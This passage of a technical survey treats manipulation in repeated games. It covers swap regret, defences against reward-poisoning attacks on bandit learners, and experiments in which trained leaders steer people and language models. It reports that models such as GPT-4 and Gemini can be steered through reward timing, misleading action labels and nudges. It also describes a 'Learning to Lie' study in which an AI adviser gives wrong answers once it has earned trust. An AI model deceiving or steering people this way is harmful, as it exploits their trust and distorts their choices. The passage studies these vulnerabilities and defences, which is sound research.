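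To move type 1 off Safe with a fixed mix, the leader has to play one of its moves at least 80 per cent of the time. To keep type 2 on Safe, it can play neither move more than 60 per cent of the time. It can't do both, so the Stackelberg value is 0.5. But suppose the leader plays long stretches of X and Y, half of the rounds each, and the follower behaves as follows:

| Leader's move | Type 1 plays | Type 2 plays | Leader earns |
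|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | Safe | 1 |
| Y | B | Safe | 1 |

Neither type has any swap regret, because type 1 always plays a best response and type 2 averages 0.6 from Safe, when A or B alone would have averaged 0.5. Separate rules could settle into this pattern if type 1's rule reacted quickly to changes and type 2's rule reacted slowly. The leader would then earn twice the Stackelberg value.

The follower can detect the loss by keeping a separate record for each complete plan, which assigns one action to every type. Whenever its plan was "A as type 1, Safe as type 2", the leader played X, so type 2 would have earned 0.4 more from A. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues call the resulting measure polytope swap regret and prove that the leader can gain no more than the Stackelberg value if the follower keeps it low. However, their method has to track every plan. With three actions, two types give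 9 plans, but ten types give 59,049. For ten types, the regret bound over a million rounds is about 800,000, even without its constant factor.

Games with several steps have the same problem, because a plan must include an action for every situation the follower might reach. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces profile swap regret, a measure that a follower can keep low efficiently. It depends only on a table of how often each pair of follower and leader choices occurred together. One can split this table in many ways into blocks where each player uses one fixed mixed strategy. For each split, one adds up what the follower would have gained by best-responding in every block, and profile swap regret is the smallest of these totals.

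A follower that sees the leader's moves is safe from manipulation exactly when its profile swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If it sees only what its own actions would have earned, it needs low polytope swap regret. Calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an efficient learning rule that keeps this regret on the order of √T. The leader can then gain at most on the order of √(dT) above the Stackelberg value, where d measures the size of the game.

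### Followers with a budget

Advertisers usually bid under a budget, so what they spend in one round reduces what they can spend later. A follower that spends early may have no money left when better opportunities come, and one that saves may wait for opportunities that never come. Therefore, no follower with a budget can have low regret against every sequence of leader moves, let alone low swap regret.

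Fikioris and colleagues replace both goals. They want the leader to earn no more than a budgeted Stackelberg value, which assumes that the follower plays the best response it can afford, and the follower to have low regret during any stretch in which the leader plays a fixed mixed strategy. Their follower forecasts the payoffs and costs that the leader's next move will produce, plays the best response within its per-round budget, and skips rounds whenever it has spent more than scheduled.

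The forecasts must be right on average for each response they lead to. With a budget, that response is usually a mixture of two actions, such as an expensive bid and no bid, so the follower tracks its errors for each pair of actions and each way of mixing them. This protects the follower from manipulation but doesn't ensure that it does well. If it overestimates the cost of a good action, it may never try that action and so never learn that it can afford it on average. A second error measure therefore gives extra weight to mistakes about cost when the budget is tight.

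When both measures are controlled, the leader's total payoff exceeds T times the budgeted Stackelberg value by at most order √T. If there are only a few steady stretches, the follower's regret on each is also at most order √T. The follower never overspends and doesn't need to know the leader's payoffs, but after each round it must learn what all its actions would have earned and cost.

Simpler rules can work in auctions. Fikioris and colleagues earlier showed that in repeated second-price auctions, a bidder that scales its bids up after underspending and down after overspending limits the leader's excess to the order of $T^{2/3}$, under a mild condition on the bidders' values. The rule is deterministic, which would be unsafe in general. In matching pennies, for example, a leader that can simulate a deterministic follower wins every round, twice as often as its Stackelberg value implies.

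### Defences against false rewards

Low swap regret doesn't protect a follower when the leader controls what it observes, because the guarantee then applies to the false rewards. The attacks by Ma and Zhou work on any no-regret bandit follower. A defence therefore has to give up some performance when the rewards are truthful or use information that the leader can't falsify.

UCB already limits the leader a little. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that if observed rewards must lie between 0 and 1, its version of UCB tries every action at least ln(t/2) times by round t, once t is large enough, whatever rewards the leader shows it. In a million rounds, that is at least 13 times. To keep the follower from learning which action is best, the leader must then change rewards by a total on the order of ln T over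 T rounds, which is still very little.

**Slower layers.** *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) is motivated by click fraud, in which bots search for a rival's advertisement and then don't click on it. The follower runs several learners at once. The fastest discards bad actions quickly, while slower ones act in only a small share of the rounds, so they receive only a small share of the false rewards. When a slow learner discards an action, the faster ones must discard it too.

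If the leader changes rewards by a total of C, the follower's regret grows roughly in proportion to C, even if the follower doesn't know C. To keep the follower on an inferior action, the leader then needs total changes nearly proportional to the number of rounds, T. When the leader doesn't interfere, the regret bound is larger than UCB's by a factor on the order of ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), a follow-up paper, presents an algorithm that further reduces the regret caused by the leader's changes. According to Rangi and colleagues, the algorithm's regret bound is on the order of KC + (ln T)² for K actions.

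Both guarantees assume that the leader chooses its changes before the follower draws an action. The attacks on UCB and epsilon-greedy followers break this assumption because the leader sees the action first. Rangi and colleagues cite a rule with a guarantee against such a leader, but changes on the order of √T are enough to defeat that guarantee if the follower doesn't know C.

**Optimistic Thompson sampling.** Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, assume a leader that sees the action first. Their Thompson sampling follower draws its value for action i from a normal distribution with mean and variance

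$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\bar C}{k_i+1}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{k_i+1},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is essentially the average observed reward, $k_i$ is the number of times the follower has played the action, and $\bar C$ is the total change it wants to tolerate. The added term assumes the worst, namely that the leader has spent its whole budget on making this action look bad. The follower therefore doesn't abandon a good action until it has tried it often enough to be sure.

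A follower that doesn't know the total change C can set $\bar C$ to √(T ln K/K), which is about 605 for three actions and a million rounds. Its regret then stays on the order of √(KT ln K) for any total change up to that amount. In the running example, a total change of 87 was enough to steer an unprotected UCB follower. The protection adds regret when the leader changes nothing. Action B's bonus falls below its shortfall of 0.1 only after about 6,000 plays, so the follower loses about 600 on B, and it loses about 600 on action C as well.

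**Checking a few rewards.** Rangi and colleagues also consider a follower that can pay to see the true reward in rounds of its choice, through an audit or a secure connection. It checks every reward while it explores, stops once it has identified the best action with probability 1 − 1/T, and plays that action for the rest of the game. It no longer uses the rewards in these later rounds, so false ones can't mislead it.

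The expected number of checks is on the order of ln T/Δ² for each inferior action, where Δ is that action's shortfall. In the running example, that is about 1,500 checks in a million rounds, ignoring constant factors. The follower's regret stays on the order of ln T, even if the leader falsifies every reward that the follower doesn't check. Rangi and colleagues prove that no follower can achieve this if its number of checks grows more slowly than ln T. They also give a UCB-based version that keeps learning. If the follower is limited to B checks and the leader can falsify rewards without limit, regret can grow like T√(K/B).

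However, checks don't protect the follower when the leader's payments are genuine. A leader could pay 0.2 for action B during the exploration phase, pass every check, and stop paying once the follower has committed to B. The follower would then play B for the rest of the game and lose 0.1 per round.

**Randomness and change detection.** Zuo suggests that UCB may be the easiest of the common rules to exploit, because the others explore at random. But when rewards are unbounded, random exploration that shrinks over time raises the leader's minimum cost only from about √(ln T) to ln T, so it is a weak defence on its own. A change-point test assumes that manipulation causes a sudden change. It quickly freed the UCB follower after the leader's switch in the toy game, but it can't detect a leader that has lowered A's reward by the same amount in every round. When the leader isn't manipulating rewards,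 false alarms make the follower discard good records.

| Defence | What it assumes | Cost when nobody steers | Total change the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower layers | Leader acts before seeing the action | Extra factor of about ln T in the regret bound | Nearly proportional to T |
| Optimistic Thompson sampling, C unknown | T is known | About √(T ln K/K) per inferior action | More than √(T ln K/K) |
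| Checked exploration | True rewards are available on request | About ln T/Δ² checks per inferior action | No amount is enough |
| Change-point test | Manipulation causes a sudden change | False alarms and extra exploration | Little more, if the changes are steady |

These defences assume that each action's true rewards come from a fixed distribution, except for the change-point test, which allows occasional jumps.

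### Followers that look ahead

A follower can also plan, for example by refusing good offers to hide its payoffs from a leader that is still learning them. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) show that the leader can treat such a follower as short-sighted but sometimes wrong in its answers, and use a search method that tolerates some errors. They apply this to security games, pricing with unknown demand and general games with finitely many actions.

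One way to limit the wrong answers is to react slowly. Suppose the follower values each round 1 per cent less than the one before, and refusing an offer would bring it 0.2 more per round once the leader responds. If the leader responds after D rounds, this prospect is worth

$$\frac{0.2\times0.99^{D}}{0.01}$$

to the follower today. With no delay that is 20, so the follower would turn down almost any offer. With a delay of 500 rounds it is 0.13, and with 1,000 rounds it is below 0.001. The follower then answers truthfully unless it is almost indifferent, and a search with seven tests takes about 7,000 rounds. The delay works only if the leader is more patient than the follower. A follower that doesn't discount the future loses nothing by waiting.

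### When a follower does better without the cap

Low swap regret is a cautious choice because, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove, no other learning rule does better in the long run against every possible leader. The same is not true of follow-the-regularized-leader rules. But a follower that knows something about its opponent can sometimes do better than it would with low swap regret. Brown and colleagues give games in which a player facing a no-swap-regret opponent never does worse in the long run, and may do better, by aiming only for low ordinary regret. They also show that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one of two no-swap-regret players would earn more per round by becoming the leader and playing its Stackelberg strategy.

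Steering can also benefit the follower, as in the contract problems where both sides earn more than under the best fixed contract. In the coordination game, followers that start at (A, A) at least double their earnings when the leader pays them to move to (B, B).

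## Experiments with people and language models

The theory assumes that the follower has a known learning rule or a regret guarantee. A leader can assume neither for people and language models, so the leader has to learn from data how they choose or rely on intuition. Both approaches have worked in short laboratory games.

### Leaders trained on human choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) simulated a person by fitting a neural network to the choices of people who had played a game without being steered. They then trained a second program, the leader, to steer the simulated person, and tested the leader on real people.

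In the main task, a person chooses between two squares 100 times and earns one cent for each smiley face. Before each choice, the leader decides whether each square will pay. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it can control when each square pays but can't make the target square more valuable overall.

The 157 participants chose the target in 70 per cent of rounds on average, compared with 76.4 per cent for the simulated person. In simulations, the leader began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the follower had settled on the target, the leader gave the other square its rewards in rounds when the follower was unlikely to choose it, so the follower did not see them. The leader then rewarded the target only occasionally, and more often for a while if the follower chose the other square. Hiding rewards this way also misleads the UCB1 algorithm.

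The second task tested attention. Over 350 rounds, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The leader controlled only the order of the shapes and did not see how anyone responded. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

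The third was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and passes any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much as it likes. People played the investor and the leader played the trustee. One leader, tested on 209 people, tried to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It learned this build-up phase and switch phase through training, without any theory of mean-based learners. This leader earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Another leader, tested on 155 people, aimed for equal earnings, and the gap between the players was smaller than with the random trustee.

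### Intuition against learning models

The two-square task comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which announced a competition to test whether quantitative models of learning steer people better than intuition does. Competitors could submit a static schedule, which fixes all the rewards in advance, or a dynamic one, which reacts to each choice. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules.

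Dan and Loewenstein first simulated a Q-learning follower, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward and usually plays the action with the higher estimate. It chose the target in the following shares of rounds:

| How the designer chose the schedule | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimized for a different model of choice | 53% | 52% |
| By intuition: the target's rewards first, the other action's last | 55% | – |

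A designer with the wrong model did slightly worse than one who relied on a simple intuition. Dezfouli and colleagues also found that leaders trained for one kind of follower did poorly with another. The leader trained for people got a Q-learning follower to choose the target only 55.2 per cent of the time, and the leader trained for Q-learning got the simulated person to choose it 58.1 per cent of the time.

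The organizers tested the submitted schedules on 3,521 people. The two best-performing entries, from Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem's *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), used no model of learning. Their algorithm, RaCaS, relies on the idea that people like regularity. It rewards every second choice of the target at first, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, and interrupts the pattern when the person tries the other action. It places the other action's rewards mostly in rounds when the target is also rewarded, or near the end.

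The 262 people who played against the two versions of RaCaS chose the target in 69.8 per cent of rounds. The better version beat the best static schedule by 3 to 8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval), so people playing against the static schedule chose the target in about 65 per cent of rounds.

The algorithm based on intuition therefore won this contest, but this doesn't show that intuition is better in general. The leader that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a model of human choice reached almost the same share under the same constraint. It is also unclear how much of RaCaS's success comes from the pattern. People who tried the other action were rewarded less often because the algorithm had hidden many of that action's rewards, so ordinary reward learning would also favour the target. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did not vary the pattern separately, and they acknowledge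 that they can't distinguish a preference for predictability from other motives, such as risk aversion.

This steering caused almost no regret on average. Participants earned about 25 rewards against RaCaS, the same as they would have earned by choosing either action every time. Because the two actions tied, a no-regret guarantee would not have protected them. Participants who played more flexibly, choosing the target in 40 to 60 per cent of rounds, earned 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the others. Each reward was worth only one cent, so people had little reason to search hard for a better strategy.

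### How language models explore

A language model in a bandit experiment usually reads a description of the task and a record of its earlier choices and their results, then names its next choice. Its parameters do not change between rounds, so it can learn only from the record.

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 through 100-round games, with 200 runs per condition. When both actions had a 0.25 probability of reward, people divided their choices about evenly. At the least random setting, the models chose the same action at least 80 per cent of the time in 90 to 97 per cent of runs. After an unrewarded choice, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched actions 3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 9 per cent of the time.

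When one action paid with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, the models with the same settings chose the better action in 95 to 98 per cent of rounds, an expected regret of 1 to 2.5 per game. But they nearly always started with the action labelled X, which was the better one in this test, so their low regret was partly luck. A follower that settles this quickly could do much worse if it started with the worse action and that action happened to pay early.

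The names of the actions matter as well. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice among actions with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one condition the labels were random strings. In another, the worst action carried the label "Highest" and the best carried "Lowest". The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task without noise, as a share of the regret from always choosing the worst action:

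| Follower | Random labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| UCB1, which ignores labels | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Two of the models did about as well as UCB1 when the labels were random. OLMo chose the worst action in every round of all ten runs when the labels were misleading. A leader that controls only the labels can steer some models without changing any rewards. Gemini was less affected by misleading labels, but its regret rose to 0.56 when they drew on knowledge about clothing.

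Austin and colleagues also lowered every average reward by 100, to −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the actions stayed the same, but the models explored much more. This shift would not affect multiplicative weights, or UCB1 after its initial trials. With these models as followers, a leader may achieve more by cutting an alternative's reward below zero than by making an equally large cut that leaves it positive.

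Training can lower a language model's regret, but the model can still settle on an action early. According to *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on bandit problems can match UCB and Thompson sampling on average, but often by exploiting known rewards more greedily, which can make them less robust over longer periods.

### Steering language models directly

In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-action experiment of Dezfouli and colleagues on language models. They trained a separate leader for each model and kept the limit of 25 rewards per action. Without steering, each action gave a reward with probability 0.25.

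| Model | Target share without steering | Target share with steering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-4, Gemini-1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were much easier to steer than people, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time. These three models rarely switched after a disappointing result. A burst of early rewards was enough to get them to choose the target, and occasional rewards kept them there. GPT-3.5 switched more readily and began to leave the target when the rewards ran out. Newer models have since replaced all four.

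GPT-3.5 was the hardest of the four models to steer in the bandit task but the easiest to exploit in the trust game. In the trust game, the leader that tried to maximize its own earnings made 377 units against GPT-3.5, compared with 273 against people. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that they earned more than their leaders. Gemini-1.5 earned 224, slightly more than the 200 it would have had by never investing, while its leader earned 205. Results from one game are therefore of little use for predicting a model's behaviour in another.

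Leaders can also influence models by the way they present choices. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) had 3,600 shopping agents each choose one product from each of six categories in a simulated grocery store. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both a preselected default and a social-influence cue shifted their choices. More reasoning weakened the effect of the default, mainly in the larger models, and strengthened the effect of the social cue, mainly in the smaller ones. Each agent shopped only once, so it had no chance to learn whether the suggestions were good.

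Repeated advice gives followers that chance, but an adviser can exploit the trust it has earned. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI member of a human team decides when to give wrong answers based on how often it has been right. Its attacks lowered the teams' scores. The researchers then gave language models the same records of right and wrong answers and asked them to divide influence among the team's members. DeepSeek-R1 did this better than people and the other models, but it and o3-mini, which both reason step by step, were the most vulnerable to the attacks.

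The evidence on payments is less direct. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which some models offered contracts and others chose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to equilibrium predictions. This suggests that payments can influence language models, but it doesn't show how much a leader would have to pay to steer a model toward a target action while it is still learning.

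### How well the theory's assumptions fit

These games are too short for the general regret guarantees to be very informative. Over 100 rounds with two actions, the proven regret bound for multiplicative weights is about 17, or two thirds of the 25 rewards that either action yields in total. The leaders succeeded by exploiting particular habits of their followers.

Those habits don't closely match mean-based learning. The intuitive schedule from the competition puts all the target's rewards in the first 25 rounds and all the other action's in the last 25. A follower that always played the action with the highest total would choose the target from round 2 to the end, because the other action doesn't catch up until round 100. The Q-learning follower chose the target only 55 per cent of the time, because its estimates give more weight to recent rewards.

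Wang and colleagues fitted a similar learning model to the language models' choices. When one action was better, they estimated that each new result moved the value of the chosen action 17 to 33 per cent of the way towards that result. At 20 per cent, a reward keeps about a tenth of its original weight after ten more trials of the same action. Because earlier rewards lose weight this quickly, a long build-up phase would add little.

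The language models stay on an action anyway because they almost always choose the one with the higher estimated value, even when the difference is small. Most estimates of this tendency were at the maximum the fitted model allowed, so a habit of repeating earlier choices, which the fitted model leaves out, might explain the behaviour better. Either way, a few well-timed rewards would help a leader more than many old ones.

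Limited exploration can also work against the leader, because a rigid follower may never try the target if another action is rewarded first. Zhang and colleagues' leaders could avoid this by withholding the other action's rewards until the model had tried the target. A leader who can only reward the target cannot do this, but an attractive label or a default might prompt the follower to try it.

Once these models are choosing the target, they may be slow to switch away when it stops being rewarded. If a model switches after 3 per cent of unrewarded choices, regardless of how many came before, the chance that it has switched reaches one half only after 23 failures in a row. At GPT-4.1's rate of 9 per cent, it takes eight. Wang and colleagues kept the reward probabilities fixed within each game, so these figures are only a projection. The trust game offers a more direct test because the leader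 cuts its repayments partway through. People and GPT-3.5 tended to keep investing heavily after low repayments, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested little even when repayments were high.
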